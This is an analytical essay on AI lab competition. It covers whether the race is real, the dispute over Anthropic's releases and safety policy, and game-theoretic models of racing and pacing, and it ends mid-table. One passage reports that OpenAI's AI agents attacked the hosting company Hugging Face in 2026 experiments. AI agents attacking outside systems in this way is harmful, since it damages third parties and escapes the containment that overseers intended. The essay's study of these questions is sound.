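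The contest between labs also differs from these cases. People at Anthropic know that OpenAI has a programme, because they can pay to use its latest model. They could still be wrong about things they can't see, such as how good a rival's unreleased models are, or whether the rival would slow down if Anthropic did.

The parallel is closer when a lab gives China as its reason for hurrying, as Amodei did at Davos. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and said the government was more interested in spreading AI through the economy. But they also described a race to AGI among American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it, so their article does not support the claim that the race between companies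 is imaginary too.

### What the other cities prove

Both of Belfield's races would have made more sense if the rivals had been real. Grace's image of cities pulling in wooden horses applies even when the rivals are real. Grace asks whether seeing other cities do this is enough to make you want the biggest horse in your own town square. A city can see how badly its neighbours want a horse, but they may know no more than it does about what is inside. With AI, Grace adds, people are fairly sure that the horse contains agents of some sort, but not at all sure that those agents are loyal.

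The Trojan horse comparison is a good answer to anyone who says that AI must be a race because everyone is racing. But it has an important limit, because the soldiers at Troy sacked only the city that let them in, while a disaster caused by one lab's AI could reach everybody. A lab that chose not to build a dangerous AI would still be at risk from its rivals' AI.

Suppose each horse has a 10 percent chance of holding soldiers, who would then sack every city. If one rival will haul in a horse whatever happens, a city that abstains faces a 10 percent risk. If the city hauls one in too, and the contents of the two horses are unrelated, the risk rises to 19 percent. Even a selfish city should then ask whether its share of the treasure is worth the extra nine percentage points. But if the same Greeks packed both horses, so that both hold soldiers or neither does, the second horse adds no risk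 and the city may as well take it. Labs train their models in broadly similar ways, so their risks are probably partly linked, which puts them between these two cases. The less risk one more lab adds, the weaker Grace's argument is as advice to a single lab, though it remains a strong argument for all of them to stop together.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. They are writing about states, and their argument that a rival might go to war to stop the leader doesn't apply to companies. But the risk of losing control does apply, so if a lab justifies hurrying by predicting explosive growth, it should also expect hurrying to be most dangerous under those conditions.

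In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum explicitly include companies in their argument. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the likely winner, and that whoever builds AGI first may still not gain a decisive advantage, so racing is generally in nobody's interest. They concede that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that each side can influence the other. Hassabis has said he would probably favour a pause if everyone joined in, which is some evidence for their view, at least among the labs.

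A lab can still answer that it doesn't need certainty. If it thinks a careless rival will very probably press on, and that its own models would be safer, it may prefer to be first even though it would rather nobody raced. Grace's image can't show that such a lab is wrong, but it does show that the lab has to argue about what is in the horses and can't just point at the other cities.

### How a belief can start a race

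Believing in a race also changes what the labs do. Arbel and Tokson use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that becomes true because people act on it. They think talk of a race could be one, because it can set off the spiral of mutual alarm known as the security dilemma.

Before ChatGPT existed, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated the dangers of the race story separately from those of an actual race. They thought the story had some basis, because company research groups were already competing for a limited pool of talented researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh was later more skeptical of the race between countries, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple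 Risk of an AI Race*. They think it far from clear that the US and China are racing, but warn that China may feel compelled to start if the story takes hold.

Companies have had reasons to say there is a race whether or not they believed it. Yi-Ling Liu recounts an early example in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. Companies and their investors have since cited China when lobbying against AI regulation, including a California bill to require safety testing. Liu and Ó hÉigeartaigh have co-written a paper on this subject, so their accounts aren't independent of each other. A self-serving claim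 can also still be true. The chief executives of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said that they want to build AGI, though Liu notes that these companies invest far less than American labs.

Believing in a race may affect how careful labs are, as well as how fast they move. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning will care less about the damage they do along the way. He blames this attitude for the experiments in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. His explanation is plausible, but a lab with no rivals could also run a badly contained experiment, and the attack alone doesn't reveal the experimenters' motives.

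Even if every lab acts on the belief, whether the race is genuine or only perceived matters when the labs learn something new. Suppose each lab's speed is 10 units plus 0.4 times the speed at which it believes its rival is moving. If both labs judge each other correctly, they settle at 16.7. If each overestimates the other by 5 units, they settle at 20, and each thinks the other is moving at 25. The mistake makes both labs faster, so each can cite its rival's speed as evidence that it was right to worry.

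| What the labs believe | Speed of A | Speed of B |
|---|---|---|
| Each overestimates the other by 5 | 20 | 20 |
| A judges B correctly, B overestimates A by 5 | 17.6 | 19.0 |
| Both judge each other correctly | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Both stop responding to each other | 10 | 10 |

Accurate information about rivals would remove the part of the speed that comes from overestimating them. If only one lab learns the truth, it slows from 20 to 17.6, but it still has to respond to a rival that is hurrying by mistake. The labs get the full benefit only if both learn the truth, and even then they don't slow to 10, because each still responds to the other's real speed. If being first brings a real gain, accurate information won't remove that response, and the labs would need to change the incentives or agree to slow down.

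If the labs respond to each other only because they wrongly believe in a lasting prize, then correcting that belief would take them all the way down to 10. But they can learn about each other much more easily than about the prize. Belfield suggests tracking how developers use computing power and watching for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing. A lab couldn't learn from either method whether the first company to build self-improving AI could stay ahead, and it might not find out until some company had built it.

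A shared belief can also create a real gain from being first. If investors think that only the leader will survive, they will give the leader more money on better terms, and a lab that falls behind will lose funding even if the investors are wrong about the technology. A chief executive who privately thinks there is no finish line would still have good reason to hurry, so persuading executives would achieve little. In that case, investors need better information.

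Corrections can also come too late. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had no bomb programme, but the project continued. Belfield thinks stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one, because a large programme creates people with a stake in its growth and the power to lobby for it. AI labs have already hired thousands of people and promised enormous sums for chips and data centres, and they would still have to pay those bills if they discovered that nobody was racing them.

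## The dispute over releasing models at the frontier

Even if the race is partly imaginary, one lab's better model could speed up its rivals. The public dispute over this claim arose mainly because of Anthropic. Some of its founders had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and they wanted a company that would study how to make AI safe. Many early supporters believed Anthropic would avoid pushing other labs to move faster, but it now competes with OpenAI to have the best model in the world.

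### What Anthropic said in 2023

Anthropic explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) why it builds advanced AI despite fearing it. It argued that safety researchers need models near the frontier because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic admitted that building such models could hasten the arrival of a dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

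Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

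Anthropic doesn't promise in either passage to stay behind the frontier. The remark about capabilities progress explains why Anthropic kept its research private, and the story about Claude describes one decision about one model. Anthropic wrote only that the gap had narrowed, so Claude may still have been ahead of anything public when deployment began. Anthropic also didn't discuss how its choices would affect other labs, an omission Andy Matuschak complained about in *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay.

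Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is better evidence of its intentions than the essay is, because the company gave something up by waiting. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and got publicity that Anthropic might have had. A paper from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, discusses "costly signals", which are statements or actions that are believable because the sender would lose something by going back on them. It presents the delay as a signal that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to set off.

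It's much less clear that the delay slowed anyone down. At most, it kept a model like Claude from the public for the six to nine months before ChatGPT appeared, or less if the first version still needed work. Word of Claude may have reached OpenAI anyway. One commenter replying to Anthropic in 2023 gave a roughly 30 percent chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. This was a guess, but if it's right, Anthropic influenced its rival without releasing anything.

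### What people thought it had promised

Several people came away from private conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed to more restraint than it had stated publicly. The writer Gwern recalled being told in late October 2022, as he understood it, that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only its second-best models and let someone else move first. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly believed that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier. A later critic reports that Nishad Singh, another early investor and a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression. These accounts are recollections or second-hand reports, and critics who raised the matter in 2024 knew of no explicit public promise.

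Anthropic's staff have given different accounts of the company's approach to releasing frontier models. One employee reportedly said in 2023 that the company wanted to be near the front but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race. Another remembered a looser strategy of thinking carefully about each release. Others told a critic that holding back may have been a priority for a time but was never a commitment.

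Amodei's remarks could support either reading. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he said labs shouldn't race ahead or build far bigger models than everyone else, and that Anthropic should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art." In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said Anthropic hadn't caused the acceleration after ChatGPT but had since done a lot "to stay on the frontier."

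Anthropic was more aggressive with investors, predicting in a leaked pitch that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Defenders pointed out that a lab could leave newcomers behind while only keeping level with OpenAI, or could build the best model and not release it. Those plans are possible, but an investor reading the pitch would hardly have expected Anthropic to choose not to lead.

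So many people reported the same impression that it probably wasn't just wishful thinking, though they moved in the same circles and may have influenced one another. Their accounts are fairly good evidence that Anthropic meant to hold back in 2022, but much weaker evidence that it committed to keep holding back after ChatGPT.

### Claude 3 and the policy since

The disagreement came into the open after 4 March 2024, when Anthropic announced three models, Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic claimed that Opus, the largest, outperformed its peers on most common tests (announcement reprinted in AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family*, 2024). It also described Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" (*Anthropic Releases Claude 3 Generative AI Models Claiming to Beat GPT-4*, 2024). Anthropic's technical paper, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, claimed state-of-the-art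 results on tests including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Critics argued that if Anthropic's claims about Opus were true, it was pushing the frontier after implying that it wouldn't, and if they were false, it was misleading its customers. Defenders replied that Opus barely moved the frontier. They said that GPT-4 had been public for almost a year and that, apart from GPQA, Opus did little better on the tests than the original GPT-4 and worse than an updated version from November 2023.

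If Opus was only roughly equal to a model OpenAI had released a year earlier, as its defenders argued, it couldn't teach OpenAI much about what was possible. But it could still take OpenAI's customers, especially if those customers believed Anthropic's advertising. So Anthropic couldn't promote Opus as the best model available and still expect OpenAI to treat it as no threat.

In its more recent documents, Anthropic doesn't treat staying behind the frontier as a goal or rule out advancing it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company must explain the benefits, "if any", of advancing the frontier when it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and justifies continuing partly by pointing to the risks that other developers pose anyway.

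The policy does restrain Anthropic if it gets far enough ahead. Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

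The new rule resembles Anthropic's approach in 2022, when the company delayed releasing Claude while the model was ahead and stopped waiting as others caught up. But the rule covers only far more powerful models, and it is meant to make them safe rather than to avoid provoking rivals. Similarly, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, a decision that DGI's *The Deferral Trap* attributes to the model's ability to attack computer systems.

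### How a release could speed up rivals

A lab with no close competitor has time to test a model for longer, or to leave a good product unchanged for a few months. Another strong lab takes that time away. In 2023, a critic of Anthropic argued that almost nobody else matched the models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released. He thought that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT, and then with a version of GPT-4 that couldn't use plug-ins or run code. In his view, when Anthropic let Claude read about 100,000 tokens at once, OpenAI needed an impressive response, and other labs would then have to match both companies.

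He guessed that over nine months Anthropic's existence had caused two significant new features and brought transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) three to five months closer. Most of that three to five months came from his belief that, without Anthropic, OpenAI would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later.

His opponent in the debate accepted that competition adds pressure but thought one more lab added little when there were already many. He also objected that releasing a product earlier doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT three months later and GPT-4 on the same day as it did, its researchers would have kept working in the meantime. The established labs also already had enough money to go almost as fast as they could.

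The delay would then matter mainly through its effect on new investment. If investors need a fixed time to react to the first spectacular product, a three-month delay would have postponed their investment by three months. If they react to the best model they can see, GPT-4 would have attracted the same investment on the same date, and the delay would have changed very little. He expected the truth to lie between these cases. He added that a later ChatGPT would have made governments slower to pay attention.

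The critic replied that an early release could bring transformative AI forward by more than the time it saved, because the effects compound: earlier investment brings in more researchers and chips, and better AI helps to build still better AI. But if those investments were going to happen anyway, making each one three months earlier brings transformative AI forward by about three months. For a larger effect, the release would have to make labs work faster from then on or attract investment that would never have come otherwise. The critic's argument about slack could justify the claim that labs would work faster, but his estimate of three to five months rested mainly on release dates.

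Their disagreement also depends on how many labs are close enough to the leader to put pressure on it. A new Claude adds little pressure if OpenAI already faces close competition from Google and several others, but it may account for most of the pressure if Anthropic is OpenAI's only close rival.

### Less testing, or less work on alignment

Soon after Claude 3 came out, the alignment researcher Logan Riggs tried to work out what people meant when they called its release "bad for race dynamics". He replaced the phrase with two checkable claims: the release would make other labs test their models less before deployment, or it would make them move resources from alignment research to making models more capable.

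To examine the first claim, Riggs asked what OpenAI would shorten to release its next model three months earlier. The options were the main training run, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, safety testing, and product work. He thought OpenAI was unlikely to shorten training because it needed a model better than Claude 3, which left safety testing and product work. Shorter testing might do little immediate harm, since most people didn't expect GPT-5 to be catastrophically dangerous, but it could set a precedent for later models that were. It could also lead OpenAI to test the next model more carefully, if this one behaved badly and embarrassed the company.

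Riggs found the second claim less convincing for existing staff. Alignment researchers have different skills and motives from capabilities researchers, so OpenAI couldn't easily reassign one group to the other's work, and he thought outsiders would hear about it if it tried. But OpenAI could still decide how to divide future chips and hires. A lab with a comfortable lead might give more of them to safety, and Claude 3 made OpenAI's lead less comfortable.

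He concluded that Claude 3 probably wouldn't make OpenAI release its next model sooner, though it might lead OpenAI to invest less in alignment than it would have with a larger lead. One commenter disagreed and thought Sam Altman wouldn't let people go on believing that Claude was better than ChatGPT. Another asked what Altman could actually do about it. Releasing a model when it is ready in February, instead of waiting until March, doesn't make the researchers work any faster.

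Riggs's questions improve on the term "race dynamics" because they separate effects that people had treated as one. But they are questions about safety, and a release could speed up a rival without affecting its safety work. Riggs mentioned that OpenAI could take resources from business products or from Sora, its video generator. If it moved chips from these to its next language model, it could train that model sooner and test it for just as long. He also thought that OpenAI might learn something from Claude 3's results that would bring powerful AI closer by about three months at most. So anyone worried about the pace of AI has to ask a third question, whether the release increased the total resources that rivals put into more capable models.

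In a later online discussion, people asked that question about Anthropic's attempts to automate AI research. One participant, a longtime critic of the company, thought this work brought powerful AI closer "at least a little, though not actually that much." He thought Anthropic still put some pressure on OpenAI to release models less carefully, because there were only a few true frontier labs. But other labs were already competing, and he didn't know of Anthropic revealing much about reasoning models before OpenAI and DeepSeek made the approach public. He thought Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic had probably mattered far more.

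Even this critic put little weight on the claim that Anthropic was still making powerful AI arrive much sooner. He was more worried that Anthropic would make the race more hostile. When a company talks publicly about using self-improving AI to gain a durable advantage, other companies and governments may decide they need one too.

### Whether another company would take its place

Anthropic's main reason for continuing to train models is that less careful companies would carry on if it stopped. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," according to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026). Anthropic gives the same reason in the policy that replaced its earlier promise not to train models without adequate safeguards. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections,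 "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the one that paused could no longer do its safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

The argument holds only if Anthropic's replacement would be about as fast. If the replacement were two years behind, the world would have two more years to prepare. Suppose three labs would reach some dangerous capability after 12, 13 and 20 months. If only the first lab stops and the others continue at the same speed, the capability arrives one month later. If only the second stops, it still arrives after 12 months. Each of these two labs can therefore truthfully claim that stopping alone would achieve little, but if both stop, the capability arrives after 20 months, eight months later than if neither had stopped.

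The second lab might also change speed. Its nearest competitor is now seven months behind it instead of one month ahead. If the second lab responds by working 10 percent more slowly, it arrives after 14.4 months, and the first lab's decision delays the first arrival by 2.4 months instead of one. But if the first lab's researchers, chips and investors move to the second, it could arrive before month 13.

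Second Thoughts judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were level in mid-2026 and the other labs were trailing. If so, OpenAI could have built almost anything Anthropic could at about the same time, so the replacement argument is strong for capability. The argument is weaker for competitive pressure, because no other lab would have pushed OpenAI as hard. Google's return in November with a new flagship model makes it a more plausible substitute for Anthropic in both respects.

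The argument was also weaker when Anthropic first raised money. One defender suggested that venture capitalists would otherwise have backed a startup that cared less about safety, and that Google would have spent its money on its own models. But he accepted that a typical alternative startup, however careless, might well have advanced AI less than Anthropic did. A slower, less careful company would not obviously have been worse, since the extra time might have mattered more than the lost care.

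Anthropic's policy partly addresses the case in which both leaders stop. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly powerful model can show that the model is safe, it will match their precautions and delay its own models until it can do so. This makes agreement easier, but it doesn't help if each company waits for the others to go first.

### Whether safety practices spread

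Even if Anthropic does speed up its rivals, it could do more good than harm by making them safer. This was an explicit aim of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Version 2.2 of the policy (Anthropic, 2025) says that the company's way of managing risk should be "exportable". Anthropic (2026) calls the result it hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. It claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy.

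The order of events supports part of this claim. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that Anthropic was the first company to publish this kind of policy. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework three months later, in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy, which is longer than "a few months" suggests. Both adopted the central idea of setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and attaching precautions to them.

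But the other two companies may not have been copying Anthropic. Riggs believed that the idea came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and METR could have influenced all three companies. Anthropic still probably made such policies easier for other companies to adopt, and may have brought them forward by some months.

This example also does little to justify releasing the best model. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, its best public model was Claude 2, which was clearly weaker than GPT-4. Other labs adopted similar policies while Anthropic was close behind the frontier, where its early supporters thought it had promised to stay. Anthropic also reports that some companies have since added biological weapons filters like the ones it uses, but a company could copy those filters whether or not the lab that developed them had the best model.

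GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it thinks being honest about limits is better than making promises nobody will keep. Anthropic says the policy's principles helped inform laws such as New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Critics allege that Anthropic lobbied to weaken that law.

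Money is a better reason to release strong models. In 2022, Anthropic showed that it could do safety research on a model without selling it, but it still has to pay for each larger model. One critic suggested that Anthropic could stay slightly behind and compete on ease of use, and guessed that a model 25 percent worse wouldn't be much less profitable. At Davos, Amodei claimed that revenue rises steeply with a model's ability. If he is right, staying even slightly behind would cost Anthropic much of the money it could spend on safety. But a rival that fell behind would also lose much of its revenue, so it would have a strong reason to respond to each better Claude model with a better model of its own.

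## Whether racing serves each lab's own interest

A lab that rushes to catch up with a rival's better model may be acting in its own interest, because it loses customers if it falls behind. But the gains may not last, or the rush may add to the risk of a disaster that would destroy the lab along with everyone else. Whether racing serves the lab's interest depends on how the rewards are divided among labs and on what the others would do if one of them slowed down.

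### How late arrivals have fared

Anthropic had nothing on sale when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so its later sales are a useful test of whether a company that enters the market late loses for good. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports the figures Anthropic disclosed when it filed to go public in October 2026.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
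|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |

Anthropic's revenues for the first three years are less than half the figures Amodei quoted at Davos. He was probably quoting the annual rate that sales had reached by each December, which is far above the year's actual total when sales grow this fast. By either measure, sales grew about tenfold a year, so coming second to market didn't stop Anthropic from growing quickly.

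OpenAI's early lead didn't protect it either. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from spring 2026, OpenAI looked unstoppable until autumn 2025. Then Google's Gemini models took some of its consumer business, and by spring Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses. OpenAI also missed its own targets for revenue and users. But it soon released GPT-5.5, and its coding tool was quickly catching up with Anthropic's.

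Anthropic entered the market late, but its technology wasn't behind, because it had trained the first Claude months before ChatGPT appeared. Meta and xAI also came late, and by mid-2026 they had spent billions of dollars for disappointing results. The record therefore shows that a lab can let a rival sell first and still do extremely well if its models are about as good, but not that a lab can let its models fall a year behind and recover.

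Customers can also leave as quickly as they came. Anthropic mostly charges by use, and its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Anthropic warned investors that large customers could reduce or stop their spending. Several business leaders told Axios that their technology teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so they could switch. This makes it harder for any lab to win the market permanently, but it also gives labs a good reason to hurry, since a lab with a worse model for two or three months could lose a large part of its income. Labs seem to gain much more from always having a model close to the best than from reaching any particular level first.

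Investors' behaviour is weak evidence of whether they expect one winner or several. Axios reports that many in the industry are betting on several, and that Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, now sells access to OpenAI's models too. But an investor would also buy shares in both companies if only one could win and nobody knew which. The high valuations are ambiguous too, because a 50% chance of $2 trillion has the same expected value as a certain $1 trillion. One investor in both labs did say that the greater worry was a single lab becoming dominant, partly because government customers need to shop around. That is a prediction about the market, but an investor in both labs would naturally hope that both survive.

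We can't tell from the sales figures of 2023 to 2026 how much a lead would be worth if AI took over AI research. In Gan's model, labs start with AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but progress accelerates so much that the first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second only three. A lab three months ahead would therefore finish when its rival was only halfway.

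Yet in the same model, even a year's lead gives a lab only a slightly better than even chance of winning the commercial prize. Accelerating research and a winner-takes-all prize are separate assumptions, but people who expect the first often assume the second.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem

Even a large prize may not be worth racing for if the race could end in disaster. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a lab, losing to its rival is worth −10, and a disaster is worth −90 to both. If neither builds advanced AI, both get zero. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters because it prevents or controls any later one.

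With a 5 percent risk that the first system causes a disaster, the payoffs are as follows, with lab A's first in each pair:

| 5 percent risk | B builds | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −4.5, −4.5 | 5, −14 |
| **A stops** | −14, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B builds, A gets −4.5 by building and −14 by stopping, so it builds. If B stops, A gets 5 by building and zero by stopping, so it still builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and get −4.5, when both could have had zero by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither lab can rely on the other's promise to stop without enforcement, because each would gain by breaking it.

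With a 20 percent risk, the answer changes:

| 20 percent risk | B builds | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −18, −18 | −10, −26 |
| **A stops** | −26, −10 | 0, 0 |

Lab A still builds if lab B does, but would rather stop if B stops. Game theorists call this coordination problem a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both labs building is a stable outcome, and so is both stopping. Hassabis's remarks about a pause suggested this problem of trust.

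The change comes at the risk where building alone is worth exactly zero. If $W$ is the value of winning and $D$ is the size of the loss in a disaster, this is

$$p^* = \frac{W}{W+D},$$

or 10 percent with the numbers above. If a disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, 1 percent is enough. If it is only as bad as winning is good, the risk has to reach 50 percent.

The formula doesn't include how much a lab would hate to lose. A lab that dreads a careless rival winning has a strong reason to keep building while the rival builds, but no reason to continue if the rival stops. So the motive Coxon described at Anthropic is compatible with a coordination problem, though people often cite it as proof that no agreement could hold.

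Amodei and Musk have both publicly put the risk of disaster at 10 percent or more. If they also think a disaster would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good, they should want to stop if everyone else does. Most people would say human extinction is far worse than that. But a chief executive who hopes AI will cure ageing in his lifetime may put an unusually high value on building it soon. And for a company that cares only about profit, extinction is no worse than bankruptcy, so it would prefer to stop only at a much higher risk than a humane person would.

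The calculation also assumes that a second lab adds no danger. If each lab's system instead has its own independent 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk when both build is 36 percent, and each lab's payoff falls from −18 to −32.4. A lab whose rival builds would then do better to stop and accept −26. With these payoffs and independent risks, the coordination problem exists only when each system's risk is between 10 and about 11 percent. Above that, stopping is best whatever the rival does. If the risks overlap, though, a lab protects itself less by stopping alone, as with Grace's wooden horses.

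### Trading safety for speed

Labs can also choose how careful to be while they build. Fudenberg and Koh describe *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, as analysing a race in which each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The value of arriving first can weaken a developer's reasons to be careful.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two careful labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each wins half the time. The winner's system has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, so each lab can expect 47.5. If one lab cuts corners, it wins 70 percent of the time, but its system has a 15 percent chance of causing the disaster. It can expect 59.5, and its careful rival can expect 28.5. If both cut corners, each wins half the time at the higher risk and can expect 42.5. Each lab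 therefore does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, but if both do it, both are worse off than if they had stayed careful.

But labs don't make this choice only once. They can watch one another and adjust, which a game with a single decision leaves out.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Past a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative.

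Dziuda explained this result to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school. If other firms are racing, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Similarly, in the 20 percent table above, both labs expect −18 from building, but each builds because it expects −26 if it stays out while its rival builds. A lab leader who warns of catastrophe and keeps building may therefore be sincere, and may want regulation because it would bind competitors too. An insincere leader would behave the same way, so we can't use the model to judge whether a particular leader is sincere.

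The critical market size also determines whether more resources make the race safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. More resources also raise the danger in a large market but can reduce it in a small one, plausibly because firms that expect to benefit from AGI spend some of them on making sure they survive. A limit on chips could therefore help or harm, depending on how many serious competitors there are.

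The claim that more firms mean more danger depends on total resources staying fixed, but a new lab might bring in money that would never have gone into AI. Gan assumes every lab has its own computing power and finds a similar pattern, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe for two labs, 75 percent for three and 81 percent for four or five. But Gan also assumes that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given speed. If each new lab adds its own danger, the labs can respond by slowing down, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

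Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to caution, because its competitors respond by slowing down. The commitment has to be believable, since rivals would have little reason to slow down if the lab could quietly reverse it the following month.

### Waiting for the other lab to stop

When labs face a coordination problem, what they know about one another matters as much as the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that learn that a rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is short enough on average, both firms always stop eventually, but each prefers to stop second, because a firm that keeps advancing until it has proof that its rival has stopped never risks being the only one to stop. Under some further conditions, this waiting pushes the technology past the point where both would have stopped with perfect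 information, by an amount at most proportional to the average delay.

When each firm also suspects that the other may never stop, the outcome depends on how strong that suspicion is. For two rational firms that would both prefer to stop immediately, Fudenberg and Koh find three possibilities:

- If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes.
- If trust is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race until disaster, and either outcome is stable.
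- If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Roughly speaking, halving the odds that a rival is unstoppable cuts that probability to a quarter.

Better monitoring doesn't always help in the intermediate case. Suppose a lab would need three months to find out that its rival had stopped. Waiting for proof would mean three more months of danger, so the lab may prefer to stop now and trust its rival to do the same. If it could find out in a week, waiting would add little danger, and each lab might wait for the other to go first. If labs could find out within an hour, one that stopped could expect a rational rival to follow almost at once, so stopping first would again be worthwhile. These times are illustrative, but they suggest that a modest improvement in monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach, while a large one would make it easier.

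### Pacing in step with safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let the two firms change speed at any time instead of stopping for good. Safety research advances at a constant rate $g$, slower than the firms' top speed of one. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the best model goes beyond what safety research can handle.

A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ when it advances at full speed and shrinks at rate $\beta$ when its rival does. If both race, each firm's profit therefore grows at $\alpha-\beta$. If both pace themselves to match safety research, it grows at $g(\alpha-\beta)$. Let $r$ be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and suppose the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ whenever they are ahead of safety. For firms that start level with each other and with safety research, and that each earn profits of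 1 a year, the two futures are worth

$$\text{pacing} = \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad \text{racing} = \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}.$$

If $\alpha-\beta=0.2$, $g=0.5$ and $r=0.25$, pacing is worth $1/(0.25-0.10)$, or 6.67. Racing is worth $1/(0.05+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the annual hazard. That is 10 if the hazard is 0.05 and 5 if it is 0.15. Racing and pacing are worth the same if the hazard is 0.10.

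This comparison shows which future the firms would choose together, but either firm might not slow down alone when the hazard passes 0.10. If both firms slow from full speed to half speed, each gives up growth of $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, or 0.10 a year, to avoid the hazard. A firm that slows alone gives up more, $(1-g)\alpha$, because its rival keeps taking its business. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan) only when the hazard exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$. This cutoff depends on $\alpha$ itself, so knowing the difference between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ isn't enough to calculate it. If $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.20.

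| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
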